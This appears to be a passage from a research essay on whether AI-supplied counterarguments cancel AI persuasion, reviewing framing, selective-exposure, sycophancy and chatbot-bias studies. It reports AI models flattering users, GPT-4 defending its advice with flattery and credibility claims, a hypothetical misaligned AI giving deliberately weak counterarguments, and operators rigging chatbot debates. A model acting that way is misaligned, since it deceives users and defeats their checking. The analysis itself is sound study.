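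It is unclear which pattern AI conversations encourage. Someone who answers a chatbot's points one by one probably does more to evaluate them as they come up than someone who skims an article. If so, conversation could lead more people to stick with the first side they hear, and late counterarguments would do less than the framing results suggest. But most of the AI's effect in the 2026 comparison with human experts faded within months, so any judgements these listeners formed mostly didn't last.

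### Repeating the reply

Chong and Druckman (2013) varied the timing and repetition of a counterframe, a frame that opposes one the audience has already encountered. The results depended on how firm an opinion people had formed after the first frame.

The counterframe always worked on people with weak initial opinions, however much time had passed, and repeating it could increase its effect. Among people with stronger opinions, whether it worked depended on the delay, and tactics that worked on the first group could be counterproductive. Chong and Druckman doubted that any single strategy would work on everyone.

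Most people have weak opinions on most policies, and a reply still helps them even when it comes late, which gives some support to the optimistic view. People with strong opinions are a problem for any automatic remedy, such as an assistant that attaches the same rebuttal every time a disputed subject comes up, because repetition that helps an undecided user may harden a committed one. Unlike a leaflet or an advertisement, a chatbot can ask how sure someone is before deciding how strongly to argue. The framing experiments used fixed texts, so they could not test whether a chatbot would make that decision well.

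### Two AI systems and one listener

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments with political chatbots in place of the written frames. In such a study, one AI would argue for a policy and another against it, to the same person, either together or some weeks apart, and researchers would measure the person's opinion before and after. Researchers have set AI debaters against each other in front of a judge, but they measured whether the judge reached the correct answer, not how far an ordinary listener's opinion moved. The claim that opposing AI persuaders cancel each other out therefore rests mainly on inference from studies of messages written by people.

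The closest evidence on what happens when people hear one side and then the other is the corrective conversation in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which implies a high *k*. But the conditions were very favourable to the correction. It came soon after the first conversation, no counterargument followed it, and it went to people who were already taking part in a study.

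Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, put two AI agents into one conversation to strengthen persuasion rather than cancel it. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One agent, running on GPT-4.1, spent five turns encouraging each participant to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent named Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts and objections. Yuu was persuaded in the third turn in two of those groups and never in the other.

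People who listened alongside the unconvinced Yuu changed their attitudes less than people who talked with the persuader alone. The difference was 0.358 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. So an AI that objects can reduce the effect of one that persuades by a useful amount.

How it did so is less clear. Yuu voiced reluctance ("I understand, but...") more than arguments against healthy eating, and Sasaki and Inaba attribute the effect to conformity, the tendency to go along with others. Participants in the group with the unconvinced Yuu had also first chatted with Yuu for five turns about their exercise, sleep or cleaning habits, while those who faced the persuader alone had no such chat, so some of the gap may come from having befriended someone who was unconvinced. Participants also did not rate the persuader as significantly less persuasive when Yuu held out, which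 is a little odd if Yuu's objections had exposed weaknesses in the persuader's arguments.

The groups in which Yuu gave in show a risk of relying on staged debate. While Yuu was objecting, participants' own acceptance was lower than in the one-agent group, but it jumped in the turn when Yuu agreed. By the end, their attitude change did not differ significantly from that of people who had faced the persuader alone, so the abandoned objections offered no measurable protection. Participants who had chatted with Yuu beforehand and then saw Yuu give in changed 0.625 points more than those who saw Yuu hold out. Mill's demand that opponents do their utmost applies to software too, because a campaign that controls both voices could present what looks like an exchange of views and arrange for the sceptic to lose.

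*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), a much smaller study, showed six people AI-generated rap battles with complete arguments for both sides of 20 Japanese policy questions, such as whether to charge for ambulances. The viewers changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases, usually by a small step. Many of these steps led away from the middle, and the most frequent one that the study lists was from neutral to mild disagreement, with 11 cases. That would fit Mill's hope that people who hear both sides form a new view instead of returning to their old one, but the study cannot establish this because it had only six viewers and no comparison group.

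### Which conditions cheap AI provides

In the framing experiments, opposing messages cancelled out when they were about equally strong and people received both, with little time between them and no way to avoid them. Cheap AI helps most with the first condition, equal strength, because someone who wants a reply to a skilled persuader can turn to a chatbot, which would do better than an elite debater.

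Even so, access to AI does not guarantee that people hear equally persuasive arguments from both sides. If a campaign uses the strongest persuader estimated from the UK experiments (15.9 points) and the listener's ordinary assistant argues back with the effect of an average conversation (9.4 points), simple subtraction leaves the campaign with a 6.5-point advantage. The campaign's opponents could build an equally strong persuader at modest cost, but only if they knew they needed one. On subjects with no organised opposition, such as a dubious supplement or a local planning decision, there may be nobody to build one.

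Whether people hear both sides depends more on what people do than on what counterarguments cost. A persuader pays to reach an audience and knows who is in it. Those who would reply often don't know who heard the message or what it claimed, because a chatbot conversation, unlike a poster or a broadcast, leaves no public trace. The basic income experiment is somewhat reassuring, since Velez and colleagues concluded that an AI company would have to argue openly to have much effect. When persuasion is open, listeners can at least tell that there is another side to ask about, which they couldn't tell from a remark slipped into advice about a household budget.

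AI could let people hear the opposing case much sooner than older media did. A newspaper reader in 2007 might have waited for the next day's letters page, whereas a chatbot user can get the opposing case within seconds, before forming a judgement based on the first argument. But persuaders can also use this speed to time their messages. If the latest message has the most influence, every campaign has reason to save its best conversations for the eve of the vote, and a scammer has reason to ask for the money before the call ends.

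Technology does less to make people listen to the opposing message than to meet the other conditions. Chong and Druckman gave participants that message, while James Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper later let people choose what to read. People at home have to choose to hear the reply when the first argument seems convincing and they see little need for a second opinion.

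## Who looks for the other side

*A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) tested what happens when people can choose what to read after seeing one side's message and before seeing the other's.

### Four weeks of reading about health care

The 547 participants were students at Northwestern University and adults from the surrounding area. They attended four sessions, a week apart, between November 2010 and February 2011, within a year of Barack Obama signing a major health care law. In the first and last sessions, they gave their view of health insurance on a scale from 1 (leave medical costs to individuals and private plans) to 7 (the government should insure everyone). The articles in favour of government coverage stressed unequal access to care, and the articles against it stressed cost. A separate group had found the two arguments about equally effective.

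Most participants read one side in the first week and the other side in the fourth. The researchers varied what happened in between:

- Captive readers received eight articles a week on unrelated subjects, such as college football and 3-D films.
- A second group received four more articles a week repeating the argument they had read first, along with four unrelated ones.
- A third group had 15 minutes a week with a web page of 35 articles and could read any of them or none. Four made the original argument, four made the opposing one, six discussed health care in other terms, and 21 were about something else. The titles made each article's subject and angle clear.

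Captive readers who saw both arguments together in the first week scored 4.88, and a control group that read nothing about health care scored 4.90, so the arguments cancelled out as they had in earlier studies. The table shows the scores of people who read the arguments three weeks apart.

| Reading in weeks two and three | First argument | Support in week one | Support in week four |
|---|---|---|---|
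| Unrelated articles | For | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Unrelated articles | Against | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| First argument repeated | For | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| First argument repeated | Against | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| Free choice | For | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| Free choice | Against | 3.74 | 3.95 |

Readers who could choose mostly kept the view they had formed in the first week, while captive readers switched sides. Among those with a choice, people who started with the case for government insurance were 1.82 points above those who started with the case against, and 1.24 points of that gap remained after the opposing articles. Among captive readers, a gap of 1.68 points became a gap of 0.88 in the opposite direction. The offset, *k*, is therefore about 0.3 with free choice and about 1.5 without it, although both figures include whatever faded by itself over three weeks.

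Everyone in the table eventually read the other side, so *h*, the reach of the counterargument, was still 1. Free choice made the counterargument less effective, apparently in part because people had become surer of their opinions and thought less of the opposing articles. Outside the laboratory, choosing their own reading can also make people less likely to encounter the counterargument at all.

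### What the readers chose

People in the free-choice group opened about eight articles per session, and on average only about one of them argued for or against government health insurance. Those few articles clearly tended to support the argument people had started with. People who had started with the case for government insurance opened about one more supporting than opposing article per session, and those who had started with the case against it opened 0.7 to 0.8 more articles against than for. The group's opinions then held up almost as well as those of people who had to read four supporting articles a week.

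This slight tilt may not have caused so large an effect. Once Druckman and colleagues accounted for each person's initial opinion, the choices made in the third week only weakly predicted the final opinion, and those made in the second week did not predict it. Certainty also rose among people who had read both sides at the start and then browsed evenly. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that free choice stabilised opinion, but it is harder to tell whether it did so through one-sided reading or because browsing made people think more about health care.

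People who had read both arguments in the first week, or neither, went on to choose almost equal numbers of articles for and against. The tilt therefore came from the first message, not from a general dislike of opposing views. A persuader who reaches someone first also influences where that person looks next, but presenting both sides together at the start may prevent this.

The study has limits. The participants knew a lot about politics, and 68% of the non-students were Democrats. The result was also weaker in one direction. Free-choice readers who began with the case for government insurance ended at 5.19, not reliably above the control group's 4.95. Druckman and colleagues suspect that on a less prominent issue people would search less and their first opinions would fade, as captive readers' opinions did. Participants also had the articles in front of them in a laboratory, which probably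 made them read more than they would have at home.

A much smaller study in the same article by Druckman and colleagues suggests that the tilt also appears in real campaigns. In May 2010, 48 Illinois voters each saw a copy of one of two congressional candidates' websites, chosen at random. Five months later, 68% of those who had seen the Republican's site said they had looked for information about him, compared with 9% of those who had seen the Democrat's. Of those who had seen the Democrat's site, 57% said they had looked for information about the Democrat, compared with 24% of those who had seen the Republican's.

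### When people want the opposing case

Selective exposure is the habit of choosing information that agrees with what one already thinks. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 300 comparisons from decades of experiments in which people typically chose among articles that agreed or disagreed with them. The average preference for information that agreed with them was 0.36 standard deviations, or about two choices in three if both kinds are equally available. Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people are willing to seek out the other side about a third of the time.

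The average conceals large differences between situations. Negative numbers in the table mean that people preferred information that disagreed with them.

| Situation | Preference for agreeable information, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.36 |
| Political subjects | 0.46 |
| Issue connected to a person's values | 0.51 |
| Issue not connected to values | 0.24 |
| People low in confidence about their view | 0.45 |
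| People high in confidence about their view | 0.23 |
| People high in closed-mindedness | 0.69 |
| People low in closed-mindedness | 0.11 |
| Opposing information more useful for the task at hand | −0.39 |

The last row is the most encouraging for optimists, but it rests on only 11 comparisons, in which people had a reason to want the other side's arguments, such as an approaching debate. Students preparing for a debate, lawyers and campaign managers will ask a chatbot for the opposing case without prompting, but someone a chatbot has just persuaded usually has no such task.

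High stakes do not seem to be enough to make people look for opposing information. In the experiments, the preference for agreeable information was no weaker when the issue could affect people's own lives (0.39) than when it could not (0.35). Albarracín pointed out that people who love a house still have it inspected before they buy it, but perhaps that is because inspection is a customary step explicitly meant to find faults. There is no similar custom for political opinions or health advice.

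People who doubted that they could defend their view were keener to avoid challenges to it (see the row on confidence). Someone who was persuaded an hour ago by a chatbot's long list of facts, and remembers only some of them, may be in that position.

The median publication year of these experiments is 1981, and most took place in laboratories with university students. Participants also chose from a short list of titles, whereas chatbot users can ask anything and can select what they read by how they word the question.

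### Asking a slanted question

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 experiments with 9,906 people on how people word their searches. They first asked people what they believed about subjects such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then what they would type into a search engine to learn more. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the search terms leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. These terms tended to lean toward what the person already believed, although the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

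Only 8% of the people who chose their own food or drink said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and the pattern remained when they were excluded. So a person can sincerely try to check a claim and still find only one side of the argument.

Leung and Urminsky measured the effect of search wording by telling some people to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and did the same for five other subjects. On all six subjects, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their search terms. The same happened when people read answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. An answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, also mentioned insomnia and a fast heartbeat, but this was evidently too little to balance the rest.

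Suppose a campaign's chatbot has convinced a voter that nuclear power is dangerous, and the voter asks an ordinary assistant how long nuclear waste stays radioactive. The answer may be accurate, but it leaves out the case for nuclear power, including its low emissions and its safety record compared with coal. A survey would record that this voter checked the campaign's claims, although for the purposes of *h* the voter has not met the counterargument.

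Chatbots may also encourage slanted questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research subjects such as universal health care and student debt, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot that ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced collection of documents. The share of each person's queries that favoured their own view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot. People also wrote longer and more opinionated messages to the chatbot. For example, one person complained about greedy colleges before asking a question.

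The comparison makes the search engine look somewhat better than it is. Its users opened more articles that agreed with them than articles that opposed them (4.5 against 3.3 on average), so they did some of their selecting after the query, when they chose what to click. A chatbot that summarises several documents at once removes that step. People's attitudes and the essays they wrote afterwards also did not differ measurably between the systems, which suggests that balanced answers made up for much of the slant in the questions.

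In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that favoured their own view, and the difference between agreeing and opposing queries rose to 43 points. A chatbot that took the opposite view lowered it only to 12 points, which was not reliably below the 16 points for a neutral chatbot. An assistant that agrees with its users can therefore reduce *h* by making them less likely to ask for the other side, and this effect is easy to miss.

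### How often people ask for a check

The best evidence on what people do when no researcher is present comes from the social network X, where users can tag an AI system under a post and get a public answer. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, which reported a lower count of requests from an earlier stage of the study.

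This is welcome evidence that many people will ask for a check when asking takes a few words. But 1.67 million requests over about eight months is roughly 7,000 a day on a network with hundreds of millions of users. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two systems. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) puts fact-checking at 21.7% of interactions with Grok, and requests for opinions and advice at 12.8%. Its fact-checking figure is presumably higher because it used a different sample and different categories.

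The answers seldom reach other readers of the post. In *Grok in the Wild*, half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. But *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, which found little overlap between the posts people asked about and those with Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. So the AI systems do seem to address claims that would otherwise go uncorrected, though mostly for the person who asked.

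Asking for a fact-check also differs from asking for the other side. Someone who asks whether a claim is true gets a yes if it is, even if the claim is selective. Most of what AI persuaders say is accurate, so a listener who checked their claims one by one would find most of them confirmed. *Fact-check?* found that most requests on X seem to express real doubt, but that some users tag the bot to mock the person who posted.

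There appear to be no published figures on how often people ask an AI for the case against something that has just persuaded them. Requests for an opposing political argument are probably rare, since so few conversations with Claude concerned elections, even shortly before the 2026 midterms.

### When the askers are not typical

Even a good estimate of *h* would not settle how much persuasion remains, because it also matters who the askers are.

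Suppose an AI persuader moves half of its listeners 16 points and the other half 4 points, for an average of 10. Half of all listeners then ask for the opposing case, which returns them to where they started (*h* = 0.5, *k* = 1). The formula gives a remaining average shift of 5 points, but the true figure depends on which listeners asked.

| Who asks for the other side | Average shift that remains, in points |
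|---|---|
| A random half | 5 |
| The half that moved 4 points | 8 |
| The half that moved 16 points | 2 |

In the second row, half the listeners keep a shift of 16 points and half keep none, so the average shift is 8 points. The counterargument eliminated the shift in half the listeners but reduced the average by only a fifth.

The formula needs one more term to allow for this. Let *r* be the average shift among the askers divided by the average shift among all listeners. Then:

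**average remaining shift = *e* × *d* × (1 − *h* × *k* × *r*)**

If the people who ask are those who moved 4 points, *r* is 0.4 (4 ÷ 10), and the remaining shift is 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.4), or 8 points. If the people who ask are typical, *r* is 1 and the formula reduces to the original.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI persuasion, but there are reasons to expect it to be below 1. People mostly ask for a check when they doubt something, and people who doubt a message have probably not been persuaded much by it. People who were convinced by the message have less reason to ask, and the health care experiment suggests that when they do look further, they tend to prefer material that agrees with it. False claims may not prompt more checks than true ones, since listeners seldom notice that they are false.

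People may be more likely to look for the other side when a decision has serious consequences. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to sell their shares or stop a medicine has more to lose than someone who merely found the argument interesting, and may call a relative or consult another assistant before acting. The meta-analysis gives little support to the idea that stakes alone have this effect, but participants in those experiments were choosing what to read and seldom had much to lose.

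A low *h*, meaning that few listeners ask for the counterargument, limits how much of the total shift it can remove, whoever those listeners are. If one listener in twenty asks, and the askers moved twice as far as average, a reply that fully reverses their shift removes only a tenth of the total.

### Changing the default

Assistants could provide the other side so that people don't have to ask for it. Leung and Urminsky tested several ways of broadening what people see, and the ones that relied on the user's effort did worst. Running a second search made no difference, though only 130 people took part in that test. Asking people, before they searched, to imagine how the opposite search term might have affected their beliefs helped more. It cut the gap between people who looked up caffeine's benefits and people who looked up its risks from 1.67 points to 0.87 on the researchers' scale.

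Changing the results themselves required no effort from the user. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about how age affects mental abilities. The researchers had instructed it to give some people the most relevant answer and others an answer covering several perspectives, both within 250 words. People who received the broader answer then viewed ageing minds more favourably (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. A company could make this change with a line or two of instructions.

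This is probably the optimist's strongest point on *h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of persuaded people ask for the opposing case and another 30% ask some other question about the subject. A broad default raises *h* from 0.1 to 0.4. If the opposing case fully undoes the shift in typical listeners, an average shift of 10 points then falls to 6 instead of 9. The default doesn't reach the 60% who ask nothing.

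The experiments also don't show whether broader answers make people more accurate. People's beliefs changed, which is probably an improvement on questions such as caffeine or ageing, where both sides have reasonable arguments. Leung and Urminsky warn that where one side consists largely of misinformation, as with Barack Obama's place of birth, broader results could expose some people to falsehoods they would not otherwise have seen. They also expect broader results to have less effect on people with strong views. Even with caffeine, broader results only modestly reduced the influence of people's earlier beliefs on their later ones.

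A default also covers only the assistants whose makers adopt it. The health care experiment suggests that the best time to show people both sides is at the start, before the first argument influences what they look for. But when that argument comes from a campaign's own chatbot, the campaign decides whether the chatbot also presents the other side.

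## What an assistant says when asked for the other side

A person who asks for the opposing case still needs a good answer. A weak one may be worse than none, since weak arguments sometimes helped the side they opposed in Chong and Druckman's framing experiments. The quality of the answer depends on how the person words the question, what the assistant can tell about their opinion, whether it has already given advice on the subject, and who runs it.

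### Questions that suggest their own answer

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model goes along with the wording of a question by asking it in two contrasting forms, such as whether men and women should have the same rights and whether men should have more rights than women. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. Anyone can try something similar with a claim they have just come to believe, by asking an assistant whether the claim is right and then, in a new conversation, whether it is wrong. If the assistant says yes both times, neither answer is much evidence for or against the claim.

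The wording of a question affects the answer even when the question is neutral. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 contested topics in 16 languages. For each model, topic and language, they requested ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Differences among the ten neutral passages accounted for 88% of all the variation, far more than the choice of model. Some of this variation is expected, because the prompts asked for different genres and aspects of a topic. But the variation was just as large when the researchers reduced the randomness in the models' output, so a single answer is a poor guide to how an assistant treats an issue.

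### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models using about 11,600 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum users had decided that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

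The researchers then tested how this affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of the forum's disputes, without knowing that its users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In a third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows the difference in scores between the two versions (supportive minus critical) on seven-point scales.

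| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In a quarrel, the other side is the other person's view of what happened, and the supportive replies were less likely to mention it. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones.

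In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants did not recognise the flattery as bias and described the supportive and critical systems as objective equally often. One reason may be that the models tended to use neutral, academic language and rarely told people outright that they were right. When a user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not reduce its effect.

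These experiments probably overstate the effect of ordinary flattery. In the live chat in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chat, so part of the gap may come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic.

### Flattery and political opinions

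*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the chatbot no special instructions for one group, told it to affirm the participant's view on gun control for another, and told it to question that view for a third. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

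Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. This suggests that counterarguments can moderate the views of people who hear them. But people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred the sycophantic ones when given a choice. At home, someone who thinks an assistant is biased can end the conversation.

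The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in opinions, and validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its assistant and leave most of the effect on political opinions in place. It could also supply the facts on the other side while keeping a friendly tone.

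*Large language models and conversational counter-arguments to anti-public sector bias* examines credibility more directly, using opinions about American federal agencies. In two of its experiments, an AI tried to convince people that the agencies generally perform quite well. A third tested whether people find an AI that panders to their view of public agencies more credible than one that challenges it. Across the project, the researchers had the AI argue in seven styles, including aggressive, didactic and sycophantic ones. They conclude that the styles varied in effectiveness and that there "may be a dark side" to AI persuasion. This suggests pandering may have an advantage, but the conclusion is too guarded to rely on heavily. The political experiments by Rathje and colleagues are better evidence that people mistake agreement for fairness.

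### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more encouraging result when they compared AI advice with no advice. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI advice, after a chat with an ordinary model, or after a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

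The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push users further apart.

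The two sycophancy figures imply that the model raised about 75% of the supporting arguments and 46% of the opposing ones. Presenting nearly half of the opposing arguments is apparently enough to have some effect. The chats also improved people's accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

The more sycophantic model brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them further apart than deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones.

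Participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, whereas participants in the other experiments preferred flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount of flattery with a larger one, so people may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. The subject probably matters too, since being wrong about a stock forecast is less embarrassing than being wrong in a quarrel with a friend.

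Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the standard models Rathje and colleagues tested had no effect on political attitudes, while models instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did. An ordinary assistant's sycophancy therefore seems likely to reduce the offset, *k*, without making it negative.

This may not hold for someone who keeps returning to the same idea. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can be misled. The user proposes an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user grows more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. Participants who had one short chat about each task had little chance to enter such a loop.

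Asking directly for objections may also reduce the problem, because an assistant that tries to please its user would then have to object, but none of these experiments tested this. The Stanford researchers found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, which suggests that small changes in a request can help.

### Assistants that defend their own advice

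An assistant can fail in ways other than agreeing with the user. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, recorded all 4,339 prompts. In many of them, the consultants tried to check GPT-4's suggestions by asking for clarification or justification or by pointing out inconsistencies.

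GPT-4 first responded to these checks with more statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be more careful and transparent, but kept the conclusion. If the questions continued, it also made claims about its credibility, restated its logic and built rapport by writing about "we" and "us". It sometimes told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and defended its recommendation in the same reply.

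The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how many consultants it persuaded, and newer models may respond differently. The consultants' questions may also have contributed to the problem, because asking a system to justify a recommendation is asking it to defend that recommendation. Asking for the best case for a different brand would have made it harder for GPT-4 to repeat itself.

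The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, using separate AI "judges" to criticise a system's output, and asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident, narrative ones. Asking for neutral answers may remove some of the salesmanship, but in the experiments on personal advice, neutral and academic language made flattery hard to notice.

### Assistants that work for the persuader

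A user may still be able to get a good opposing argument from a flattering or stubborn assistant by asking a better question. An operator who wants the user to stay persuaded can prevent this. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, gives a hypothetical example in which a politician relies on a very capable AI that has been right many times. The AI tries to convince the politician that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. When the politician asks for evidence against this, the AI supplies "the worst counterarguments available".

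The essay is a thought experiment that deliberately assumes the worst about the motives of an AI far more capable than today's. The tactic would not require such an AI. A campaign could tell its chatbot to answer every request for objections with two or three that are easy to refute. This would probably protect the original message better than a refusal, which might make the user suspicious. The user would believe they had checked the other side and found little there. They might not become suspicious later either, since people are bad at noticing when an adviser is consistently wrong.

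Companies can already give an assistant a point of view. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that businesses building on Claude may configure it to reflect their values and perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that most of their safeguards against taking political sides were easy to get around, with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 the exceptions.

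However, companies have far from complete control over their assistants' opinions. The social media company Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles. But when The Washington Post tested Arya in June 2026, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok also leaned left more often than right, but its position on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's. That looks like deliberate steering on one subject, which users are less likely to notice than a general slant.

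### How even-handed are the leading models?

When people ask neutrally and nobody has assigned the assistant a side, the leading models can usually argue for either side. Anthropic tested this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model scored well if its two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Four of the six models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%.

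Anthropic tested its own products alongside its competitors' and used Claude as the judge, but GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives scores of 95% and 96% for two later Claude models.

Amayuelas and colleagues applied a similar procedure to their 11 models and judged 85.5% of pairs even-handed. The figure was between 60% and 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance was in the same direction in every model. So the opposing case tends to be weakest on some of the subjects people argue about most.

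Other tests rank the same families of models very differently. The Washington Post classified the arguments in answers to political questions. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each model. A panel of four models then judged whether each model tested had stayed neutral. A high percentage is good in the second and fourth columns of the table and bad in the third.

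| Family | Even-handedness on paired requests | Short answers with only left-leaning arguments | Long conversations that stayed neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 7% (3.1 Pro) | 30% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Claude | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 57% (Opus 4.8) |
| GPT | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's test and did worst in Vetto's, but the two tests measure different abilities. The paired requests come closest to measuring what someone wants when they ask for the other side, because they test whether a model will argue for it properly. Vetto's test measures whether a model can withstand pressure from its user, which matters when people argue with its reply.

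The Post's test shows what people get without asking for both sides, but AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view. GPT did much better with more space. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study led by the university in which six models produced about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, while Grok's deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender.

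A longer answer can still favour one side. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics and compared the answers with lists of the main arguments for and against. Even with 1,000 words, no model included more than 58.4% of the listed arguments. All eight emphasised socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments more, including them more often, keeping them when space was short and giving them more words. Models can also place one side's arguments first, or mention an argument only to dismiss it.

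Someone persuaded of a position that the models favour may therefore get a somewhat weaker opposing case than someone persuaded of the reverse. This is a clear disadvantage if the aim is to cancel out persuasion, but not necessarily if the aim is to correct false beliefs. The Decoder notes that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus, and an assistant that gave them equal space would be less accurate.

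### Asking the same assistant, a rival or the sources

An assistant asked to criticize its own argument already has the claims it needs to answer in the conversation. But it may defend what it has said, and the user has usually revealed an opinion by then. A new conversation with the same assistant removes both problems if the user doesn't restate the opinion, though it doesn't help when the operator wants a weak reply.

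After a conversation with a campaign's or a seller's chatbot, a rival company's assistant is the better choice because it isn't under the campaign's or seller's instructions. The user has to copy the claims across, preferably without indicating agreement. Switching does not remove the shared leanings that Amayuelas and colleagues and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found. Models probably share these leanings partly because companies train them on much the same data, or even on each other's output.

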